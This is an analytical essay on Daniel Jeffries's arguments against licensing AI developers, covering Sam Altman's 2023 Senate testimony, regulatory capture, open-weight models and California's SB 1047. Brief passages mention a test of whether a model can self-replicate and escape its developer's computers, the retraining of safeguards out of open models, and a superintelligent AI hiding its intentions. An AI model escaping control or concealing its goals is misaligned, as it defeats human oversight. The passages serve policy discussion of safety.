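# Daniel Jeffries on AI licensing and regulatory capture by the large AI labs

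## The 2023 proposal to license AI developers, and who Daniel Jeffries is

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the developers of the most powerful AI models. OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about six months earlier, was one of the few companies that such a rule would have covered, and critics soon asked why a market leader would want it. Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer and entrepreneur, has worked for much of his career with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. He argues that licensing AI developers would shield the largest companies from competition and destroy open-source AI in the name of safety.

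### What Altman asked for

Three witnesses testified that morning before the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law: Altman; Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a sceptic of the AI industry's promises. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them to propose two or three rules in plain English. Altman's answer, in the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is the most concrete version of his proposal.

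He would first create an agency to license developers for any work "above a certain scale of capabilities", and it could withdraw their licences. He would base safety standards on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. He would also require audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency alone would judge a model.

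Senator Lindsey Graham had already compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. He wanted an agency that could put a careless company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman agreed that the agency should "clearly" have this power.

Altman had been less definite in his written testimony. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain threshold of capabilities, together with incentives to comply. Registration can be much less demanding than licensing, since a developer may only have to tell the government what it is building before it continues. In his later answers to Graham and Kennedy, Altman no longer mentioned registration.

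Altman was also unclear about which models would need a licence. Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need one, and Altman said yes. Senator Mazie Hirono then said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and Altman told her the scheme was not for what models could do at the time. He had in mind the approach of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. On that reading, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in May 2023, would not have needed a licence.

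The senators were mostly charmed. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". The article itself concluded that the licensing plan "isn't ready for prime time". Altman's emphasis later changed, and in May 2025 he warned senators against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025).

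### What a licence would change

Under a licensing regime, a developer applies to a regulator and may not build or release the model until the regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. A disclosure duty lets the developer go ahead without approval, as long as it publishes or reports certain facts. The law punishes a failure to disclose or a false report, but it doesn't give officials the power to stop the release.

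Montgomery wanted companies to disclose what data they had trained a model on and how it performed, and to assess the effects of high-risk systems on the public. She also wanted the strictest rules to apply to particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than to the technology itself. IBM calls this "precision regulation"; a more general name is use-based regulation. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, but conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Hirono saw that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to decide how a law based only on uses should treat the model.

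Marcus wanted much stricter controls than Montgomery did. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. Before getting a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case showing that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would examine that case. He also wanted the licensing agency to monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them.

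A start-up with a year's money in the bank may not survive a licensing review of uncertain length, while a large company usually can. So people who worry about competition tend to object far more to licences than to disclosure rules, even when both have the same safety goal.

Any licensing law must also define the models it covers, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to try to define them. Altman replied that the easiest line to draw, though perhaps not the best, was the amount of compute that goes into a model. Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips, and a compute threshold sets the total above which legal duties apply. Later proposals have used 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

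Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a standard language model by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of that threshold. The method's main attraction is that a developer can make this estimate before training starts. Its weakness is that the amount of calculation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold would have to move over time, and might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods.

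Altman said he would prefer to define the line by capability, which is harder to write into law but more accurate. Asked for examples on the spot, he suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. The first example shows how hard such a law would be to draft. Marcus had told the same hearing about early research in which language models changed their users' views, so that threshold might have covered products already on the market. Altman told Hirono he did not intend to do that.

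### Open weights

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download this file. OpenAI did not do this with its strongest models in 2023. Altman wrote that the company shared those weights only with Microsoft, its partner, and gave everyone else access to the models through its own services. He said the company did this to protect its intellectual property and to watch for misuse and act on it.

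Like many people, Jeffries calls open-weight models open source. Strictly, open-source AI comes with everything others need to study and rebuild the model, including the training code and information about the data. A commenter on Jeffries's essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* (about autumn 2023) compared weights alone to a free compiler that people may run for any purpose but cannot rebuild, because it comes without its source code.

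A licence that the government can withdraw is hard to apply to open weights. An agency can order a company to switch off an online service, but it has no practical way to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argues that developers who have released the weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree with this description but see it as the advantage, because no single company then decides who may use the model or how.

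### Small companies and regulatory capture

Altman said more than once at the hearing that he did not want to hold back small developers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He said start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects needed room to work but would still have to follow some rules, since a smaller model can also do great harm.

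The exemption Altman promised is substantial, but it depends on how capable a model is rather than how big the company is, so it protects open-source AI only while it lags behind the leading models. Altman told Ossoff that "models that are less capable" could go ahead under a different framework. A start-up or open-source project whose model caught up with OpenAI's best would need a licence. The open-source project would also face the problem that nobody can recall a model file once it has been released.

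Marcus spoke next and called the danger by its usual name, regulatory capture. He said officials might only appear to act while imposing so much burden "that only the big players can do it". George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account in economics, holds that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can keep new competitors out of a market, which established firms find hard to do alone. Stigler thought firms often get their way because each has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

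Several senators at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing had similar worries. Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Blumenthal was uneasy about rules that "enable the big guys to get bigger", and about an agency with so little money or scientific expertise that the companies would "run circles" around it. These problems are different, because an honest, well-staffed agency can still enforce a rule that only rich companies can satisfy. This form of capture matters most for a licence.

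Cory Booker raised the industry's concentration, with Microsoft backing OpenAI and Google backing Anthropic. Altman conceded that only a few companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models, but he saw some benefit in this because regulators would have fewer companies to watch. His concession matters for the capture argument because, if cost already keeps nearly everyone from training such models, requiring a licence for them would exclude few additional start-ups. Its main effect on competition would be on well-funded latecomers and companies that want to give their weights away.

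Marcus wanted an agency and pre-release review despite the risk he had named. Others thought that risk was reason enough to reject licensing. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published an early case against licensing that July. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. Critics have continued to use the phrase "regulatory capture". Axios reported in July 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who applied it to the growing scrutiny of open-weight models.

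### Daniel Jeffries

Jeffries came to this dispute from the open-source software business. By his own account, he first worked with Linux, a free operating system, in 1998, when recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary competitor. He worked as a system administrator and made a good living repairing unstable Windows servers. He then joined Red Hat, which sells Linux and support for it to businesses, when it had about 1,400 employees. Part of his job was pitching Linux to older administrators, who told him that only proprietary systems could be safe and secure.

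He later moved into AI. TWIML's *Daniel Jeffries*, a profile on a machine-learning podcast's site, lists a job at Pachyderm, a maker of data tools for machine learning, and confirms that he was Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI. An earlier profile, TWIML's *Dan Jeffries*, says he held that post while he was also managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group for companies that make tools for building AI. It puts the readership of his articles at more than five million. He went on to found Kentauros AI and is its chief executive. Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries* also names him as the author of *Future History*, a newsletter about technology and the future.

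Of these employers, Stability AI is the most closely connected to the licensing debate. It released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and adapt, and Stability AI's *Emad Mostaque, Unleashing AI* describes the company's business as building and funding such open-source AI. The Senate hearing record lists a letter from Stability AI dated 13 May 2023, three days before Altman testified.

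Jeffries therefore has a professional stake in open source. He has held senior jobs at companies whose products depend on openly released software, and a law that kept developers from publishing weights would damage that kind of business. OpenAI had the opposite commercial interest in 2023, because it sold access to models whose weights it kept, and a good open-weight model is a cheap substitute. (Altman told Kennedy that he personally held no equity in the company.)

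No direct reply by Jeffries to the May hearing has turned up. He criticized licensing later that year in the essay on open source, which calls the licensing of model makers a form of regulatory capture but mentions neither Altman nor the Senate.

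## Jeffries's argument against licensing, and the replies to it

Jeffries published "It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again" in his newsletter in the autumn of 2023. It was out by 31 October, when Malcolm (2023), in *Re*, answered a forwarded copy on the nettime mailing list. (A reader's comment under the essay links to OpenAI's leadership announcement of November 2023, but that only dates the comment.)

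The essay is a polemic, and Jeffries calls some of his opponents fanatics and "Doomsday cultists". He never lays his argument out in order, but it comes to this:

1. Open-source software is now the basis of 90% of the world's software, although its proprietary competitors once called it dangerous.
2. Open software is safer than closed software, because more people can find its flaws and fix them.
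3. No company or agency stays trustworthy for good. Its people change, its secrets leak, and it is hard to remove.
4. Nobody can foresee how people will misuse a technology, so developers find its faults only after releasing it.
5. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are guesses, and governments should not make policy from them.
6. Licences for model makers would keep others from competing with the companies already in the lead.
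7. Therefore governments should let people build and publish AI models freely, and should regulate dangerous uses instead.

Jeffries mentions licences only twice. He spends most of the essay attacking a ban on powerful open models, which is a more drastic measure. He doesn't discuss the possibility that a government could license a handful of developers and let everyone else publish weights. His point about competition isn't enough on its own to reject licensing, since a licence that reduces competition might still be worth having if it prevented a large enough harm. His case against licensing therefore depends largely on what he says about security and risk.

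### What Mustafa Suleyman had proposed

Jeffries singles out only one advocate of licensing, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later founded Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. Jeffries writes that Suleyman wanted to make advanced open-source AI illegal, and that Suleyman and a few other leading figures wanted licences so that nobody could compete with their companies.

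Suleyman wanted the government to license powerful AI systems, and he credited the safety of aircraft to "an extremely strict licensing regime", according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He had also told the Financial Times that the United States should make every buyer of Nvidia's chips accept at least the safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*). His company, Inflection, was one of the seven, so the rule would have bound its competitors to promises it had already made.

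Suleyman was milder on open source than Jeffries suggests. In a September 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. He worried about models 100 to 10,000 times larger. He agreed with his interviewer that restrictions on open release should start early, but accepted a critic's comparison of the task to stopping rain with your hands. Asked what should become law, he listed audits of the size of each company's latest model, a framework for dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons coaching, and a ban on using models for electioneering.

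But Suleyman expected these future models soon. He thought Inflection would train a model 100 times larger than the current best within 18 months, and that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier. On those estimates, the restrictions he had in mind would have begun to affect open-source developers around 2027, so Jeffries had reason to take them seriously. His claim about motive is harder to support. Suleyman admitted to "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and hoped other people would make the argument too, which fits Jeffries's suspicion but doesn't show that the worry about safety was a pretext.

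### Competition and the cost of compliance

The best support for Jeffries's economic claim comes from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Wheeler writes that this licensing was anti-competitive in practice and enriched incumbents. Broadcast licences originally came with expectations about fairness and diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got those expectations weakened or removed.

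The comparison is imperfect. Two radio stations can't share a frequency in the same place, so every spectrum licence excludes someone, whereas a government could license every AI developer that met its standard. Wheeler also differs from Jeffries on the remedy. He would drop the licence but create a federal agency to set and enforce standards for all AI providers.

Jeffries gives no figure for what a licence would cost, so the numbers here are illustrative. If testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $2 million a year, a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of its revenue on them, which is 2,000 times the 0.01% that a firm with $20 billion would spend.

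If the law exempts firms with less than $100 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.01% of its revenue, so the rule no longer favours the large firm. The small firm would start paying if it grew to $100 million, but the same $2 million would then be only 2% of its revenue.

The exemption Altman offered the Senate depends on the model's capability, so a small firm with one of the most capable models would owe the full 20%. But training such a model is expensive. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, and a firm that can raise that much can probably raise another 2%. Its investors would worry more that the regulator might refuse permission after the firm had spent the money.

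Neither exemption helps a small firm whose product runs on another company's open-weight model. If the terms of a licence stop Meta from publishing its weights, a firm using them loses a free input and may have to buy access from a closed lab. Jeffries's argument about competition is most convincing here, as an objection to the ban on open release more than to the licence fee.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but they accept part of the criticism. They write that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator is competent, and that the people who design it should combat this. They suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, independent experts, and a waiting period before former regulators take jobs in the industry. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind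 or Microsoft, and Howard drew attention to such connections.

Jeffries uses the history of Linux to argue that incumbents can't be trusted on this subject. By his account, Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates of Microsoft called Linux "communism" and "cancer", and Microsoft now runs most of its Azure cloud business on it. If Microsoft had succeeded in destroying Linux, he writes, it would have destroyed its own future revenue. The story is a good reason to be suspicious when a market leader warns about an open competitor, but a particular warning could still be true. Nobody can safely test a claim about bioweapons the way customers could test Microsoft's claims, by running Linux on a few servers.

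Open models may also do less for competition than Linux did. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) disputes that they break up the industry's oligopoly at all. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases open models itself, lists Google, Meta and Alibaba among the others that do. In *Re*, lynx (2023), a pseudonymous critic on nettime, made a related point about Android, which Google built on open-source code and still controls. Jeffries doesn't mind rich companies building proprietary products on open source. He calls that the beauty of open source, but he wants everyone else to have the same building blocks.

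### Whether open models are safer

Jeffries starts his argument about security with cryptography. He writes that governments protect their secrets with published algorithms because more mathematicians can then look for weaknesses. A secret algorithm offers only "security through obscurity", which fails once an attacker figures out how it works.

Weights are harder to inspect and correct than source code, which weakens the analogy. A reviewer can find a faulty line of source code, correct it and send out a patch, but nobody can read through a model's billions of weights to find the part that would help a user make a weapon. A commenter on the essay also called weights opaque and asked Jeffries which aspects of open source he cared about.

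Researchers can still learn a lot by experimenting on downloaded weights. They can watch a model's internal calculations and retrain it to see what changes, so open weights do allow more people to inspect models. Jeffries says open-source developers lead in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers. Atkinson, who is sceptical of most claims for open AI, also counts this research among its benefits.

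Repairs are the harder problem. People who use encryption want it to work, so they have good reason to install the fix when somebody finds a flaw. But a criminal who has downloaded a model wants its safeguards to fail, and can keep the old copy or train the safeguards out. In 2023 Suleyman thought this retraining took significant expertise. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander assumes that anybody can download a model and retrain it to hack.

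Anderljung and colleagues point out that security researchers keep a newly found vulnerability quiet until the affected company has had time to release a patch. They recommend similar caution with the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. They say developers should not release these models openly until they can show a safe way to do it, though open release of other models can be an important public good. Howard objects that an open frontier model could never meet this condition, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose afterwards. If he is right, the condition would amount to a permanent ban on open release of frontier models.

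### Gatekeepers and public testing

Jeffries doubts that closed companies could protect the public even if they wanted to. His example is Equifax, one of the three companies that hold Americans' credit records. It leaked the personal information of half the country, he writes, and "Nobody yanked them out of the system." He has the same doubt about government agencies, which may lose their purpose when new people take over.

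Equifax is an awkward example for an opponent of licensing, since supporters want licences partly so that a government can remove a company that fails. Jeffries could reply that, in Wheeler's experience, regulators end up protecting licence holders. An agency might also hesitate to shut down a company whose models much of the economy was using.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposes that licences require security against theft, including limits on who can reach the weights, programmes against insider threats and secure hardware. These measures make theft harder but not impossible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several websites. Jeffries can cite this as proof that restrictions on access fail. Anderljung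 and colleagues cite it to show how fast a model spreads once leaked.

Jeffries then argues that nobody can find a model's faults by testing it in private. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, for political disinformation. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the most common malicious use was advertising spam. ChatGPT's users exposed many more problems, and OpenAI used what it learned to improve the model and its safeguards.

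Anderljung and colleagues agree that users find problems that developers miss. They cite a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. But OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so it could still change the model and cut off abusers. The GPT-3 and ChatGPT examples support early public access but don't show that a developer should publish the weights. lynx adds that political manipulators may start using a technology later than spammers do, when it is too late to withdraw it worldwide.

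### The case for acting before harm

Supporters of licensing agree with Jeffries that developers can't predict everything a model will do. He concludes that developers should release a model and learn from its use, while Anderljung and colleagues want it tested first because the public may be unable to recover from some mistakes. They add that safeguards are unreliable because determined users keep finding ways around them. A dangerous model can also spread quickly. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than build one.

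Ordinarily, a court can fine a developer or award damages only after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying encourages care, but less so when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, or when the culprit is a foreign government or a criminal whom no court can reach. Smith therefore prefers rules that apply before release. He describes how a data centre owner such as Microsoft might need a licence to host the training, and a developer such as OpenAI might need one licence to train the model and another to offer it to customers.

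Anderljung and colleagues justify requiring a licence for training as well as release by arguing that someone could steal a model before it goes on sale. They note that the United States already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register with the government. Their proposal is also narrower than a reader of Jeffries's essay would expect. They thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 could be too burdensome, and they would reserve it for models that might cause large-scale harm when other rules looked inadequate.

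Jeffries's attack on extinction estimates doesn't address much of the case made by Anderljung and colleagues, who don't rely on such estimates. They ask for tests of specific abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, which evaluators can measure, if imperfectly. Jeffries is right that nobody has a statistical model behind the 95% chance of doom that he attributes to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, and a legislature would be foolish to write that number into law. But the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make the risk zero.

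His comparison with driving has a similar gap. He writes that people accept a 1 in 93 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident because cars are worth it. But most of them chose to get into the car, while the victims of an attack using an open model would have had no say in the model's release.

Even people who fear AI takeover disagree about when to act. Alexander would wait for the first serious incidents before restricting open weights, because he expects governments to respond quickly to a hacking wave or a small bioterror attack. He estimates that the best open models are only about six months behind the closed ones, much less than Suleyman expected, but thinks this is enough time for a warning. He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it was too late. A ban after the first incident would still leave already released models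 in circulation.

Licensing still has prominent supporters. In July 2026, three leading AI figures, including Amodei, proposed bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to the most dangerous frontier systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### What Jeffries would regulate instead

Jeffries supports some regulation of AI. In the essay he says makers of self-driving cars should meet a higher standard of risk assessment and interpretability, because their machines can kill people. He objects to the EU's AI Act for putting social media algorithms in the same "high risk" category. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that "the practical legislation is on the use cases, on security", and named autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and the cloning of a mother's voice to swindle her child out of $5,000.

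Under Jeffries's approach, a carmaker would still have to satisfy a regulator, and a swindler who used a cloned voice would still go to prison. The publisher of the voice model would not be liable. Jeffries compares the publisher to the makers of Photoshop and kitchen knives, who aren't liable for what their customers do. He has described this approach in only a few sentences, and hasn't said what a carmaker would have to prove or whether a company that sells voice cloning as a service should check its customers.

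Howard had worked out a similar position in more detail three months before Jeffries's essay was circulating. His essay was a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and he discussed the paper with its lead authors in GovAI's *Webinar* that summer. He would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, require advance safety checks for some kinds, and secure equipment that an attacker would need, such as DNA printers. Unlike Jeffries, he doesn't dismiss the possibility of extremely powerful AI. He argues that licensing would be worst if such AI were built, because a few companies would have full use of the most powerful technology in history while everyone else got a restricted service. His argument is better than Jeffries's because a reader who takes catastrophic risk seriously can accept it.

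Rules about use are weakest against people who already intend to break the law. Making a bioweapon is a crime with or without AI, so also banning the use of AI for it would deter few terrorists. Howard proposes guarding the laboratories and DNA printers. Anderljung and colleagues also want DNA suppliers to screen orders, but they expect sector-specific measures to leave some of the gravest risks uncovered. Howard complains that they assume this without studying it.

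Governments can also combine the two approaches. An article in Lawfare points out that in aviation, the authorities approve a new aircraft before it flies, then decide who may fly it and how the owner must maintain it. Jeffries would accept such controls on a self-driving car but rejects them for the general-purpose model inside it, which its developer may have published for anyone to use.

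## Jeffries on California's SB 1047 and its compute threshold

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill with specific provisions for Jeffries to argue about. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press' tracker entry, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Between the Senate vote and the veto, legislators amended the bill so often that an accurate claim about it could be out of date within a month.

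### What the bill required, and of whom

As introduced, SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought the performance test would catch start-ups. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he pointed out that open-source developers kept matching older models with much smaller ones, so an efficient small firm could come under the law without spending much on computing. An amendment of 5 June dropped the performance test and limited the bill to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing.

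Jeffries wrote about the bill in late May, when the 16 May text was current. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that text with the June changes marked. Before training a covered model, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

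A developer that couldn't claim the exemption had to protect the model's weights from theft, write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. It also had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying. The bill barred it from releasing the model while there was an unreasonable risk that somebody could use it to cause such a disaster.

This wasn't formally a licence, because the developer made these judgements itself and didn't need an official's approval. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, said he had rejected a proposal to require a state licence before release. The bill relied on lawsuits by the attorney general. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a court could award damages or order a shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalty could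 be up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

One version of the bill came close to licensing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) describes amendments that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. An auditor could have delayed a release by withholding the certificate, although the committee was right that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". The final version required a yearly audit instead.

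### Jeffries's post of 26 May

Jeffries attacked the bill on X five days after the Senate vote, calling it the "California AI Control and Centralization Bill". Jeffries attributed three goals to it:

1. Only a small group of companies, under a special government agency, would have the right to create advanced AI.
2. Open-source AI would be destroyed.
3. Model makers would be liable for the rest of their lives for any misuse of their models.

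The first goal doesn't match the bill's text. The bill set no limit on the number of developers, and the new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed certificates and advised the attorney general but could not have refused permission. A company catching up with the leaders also had an easier route than they did, because it could claim the exemption by showing that its new model was no more capable than an already exempt model. That route would have closed once the leading models were too dangerous to qualify.

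Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, rejected the idea that it would protect OpenAI from competitors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he put the cost of training a GPT-5-level model at hundreds of millions of dollars and guessed that safety testing would add less than 1%. Jeremy Howard worried more about legal risk than testing costs. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he wrote that the creator of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody will misuse it, so only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford the liability.

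Jeffries's third goal has some support in the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a continuing duty to re-evaluate safeguards as models improve. Other critics shared his concern. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". But Jeffries's phrase "any misuse or crime" is far too broad for a bill about mass casualties and $500 million losses. Wiener also noted that existing law already allowed people to sue a developer over harm from a model of any size.

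Much of the post is about Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of the bill's three sponsors. Jeffries had listened to Hendrycks for several hours and called him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". He alleged that Hendrycks knew the campaign's claims about protecting open source and fine-tuning were false, and that the deception was "100% intentional".

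His evidence was his own reading of the bill and Hendrycks's belief that there is an 80% chance AI will kill everyone. From the New World's *Need to Know* quotes the journalist Tim Lee, who also attributes that estimate to Hendrycks. That belief gives Hendrycks a motive for wanting strict rules, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved what he said about this bill. Wiener, the bill's author, had said much the same about open source in his public letter six days before the post, and a sincere supporter could have believed his account of it.

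Hendrycks did not respond when Goldman asked him for comment on the dispute that July. He had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". He also said the bill focused on national security and would legally require testing that most companies already did. He did not directly address the charge of deception in these remarks.

### Did the shutdown duty reach strangers' copies?

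Jeffries's case that the bill was a "de-facto ban" on advanced open-source AI depended mainly on the shutdown clause, which he quoted accurately. It required a developer to be able to stop all copies of its model, including derivative models, on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". He took this to include a copy on a stranger's computer, which no developer could switch off. This was a real practical problem, as Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* noted that people had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 model more than eight million times in one month.

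Alexander read the clause as applying only to copies the company still held. He admitted in a footnote that the wording was "a little ambiguous", but said the bill defined a person as a corporation and that Wiener's office had confirmed the narrower meaning. He was wrong about the definition. It begins with "an individual" and then lists companies and other groups, so the clause, taken literally, could cover a hobbyist's laptop.

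A better argument for the narrow reading is that almost every computer outside government belongs to a person or company, so on Jeffries's reading the words about custody and possession would exclude hardly anything. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on the operators of large computing clusters, which may explain why the drafters wrote "a person" instead of "the developer".

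Jeffries's reading was therefore possible, but a court probably wouldn't have chosen it. Wiener had also rejected it when he said in his letter that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced the model. Jeffries didn't mention this or the exemption that removed the duty altogether for a model whose developer could rule out hazardous capabilities.

Still, developers had good reason to want the promise in the bill itself, since a court may give a senator's letter little weight. The 5 June amendment replaced "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded copies obtained under a standard open licence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, regretted the effect on safety. He observed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill excused open models from a rule that closed ones had to follow.

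Some critics kept making the shutdown argument after June. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, objected that developers wouldn't build on models that might become inoperative (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). By then, businesses running their own copy of a model no longer faced this risk, though those using a model on its developer's servers still did.

Another part of the bill posed a more lasting threat to open models. If tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer needed reasonable safeguards before releasing it, but users of an open model could remove them. Alexander accepted that this would eventually stop companies from open-sourcing such models and thought that was probably a good thing. Opponents called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill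 coalition letter* (2024). This is the most defensible version of Jeffries's claim that the bill would destroy open source, but it depends on models becoming dangerous enough to fail the tests, which Wiener thought might never happen.

### Who would answer for a fine-tuned model

Jeffries's second claim about the bill's text was that a model's original maker would be liable if someone fine-tuned the model into something dangerous. He cited the definition of a hazardous capability, which included abilities that appear only after fine-tuning by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". That clause told developers to consider, when testing a model, what a skilled outsider could get it to do, and didn't make anyone liable.

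Other clauses come closer to supporting Jeffries. The bill required a developer to guard against critical harm from both its original model and derivatives of it. The May text counted any modified copy as a derivative, no matter how much training someone else had added, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. The developer could have been liable for someone else's version, but Jeffries left out the condition that it must have failed in its own duties, such as putting reasonable safeguards in place.

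He also said the campaign was wrong to claim that fine-tuned models were protected. The campaign's claim was true for people who built applications on someone else's model, who had no duties because the bill excluded them from its definition of a developer. But the original developer was at risk.

Under a rule the legislature introduced on 5 June, a fine-tuned model would stop counting as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that had gone into the original. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, showed how little this would help. His example was Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B that outsiders had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original's output described the Uyghur detention camps as a lie, whereas Dolphin's output stated that China had detained an estimated one million or more people.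 Under the 25% rule, Qwen's developer would still have been responsible for Dolphin's answers if the bill had covered Qwen.

Howard proposed regulating deployed systems but not the release of weights. Mowshowitz thought a developer should stay responsible after light fine-tuning. He argued that if any change ended that responsibility, open models would effectively have no rules, because safeguards are so easy to undo.

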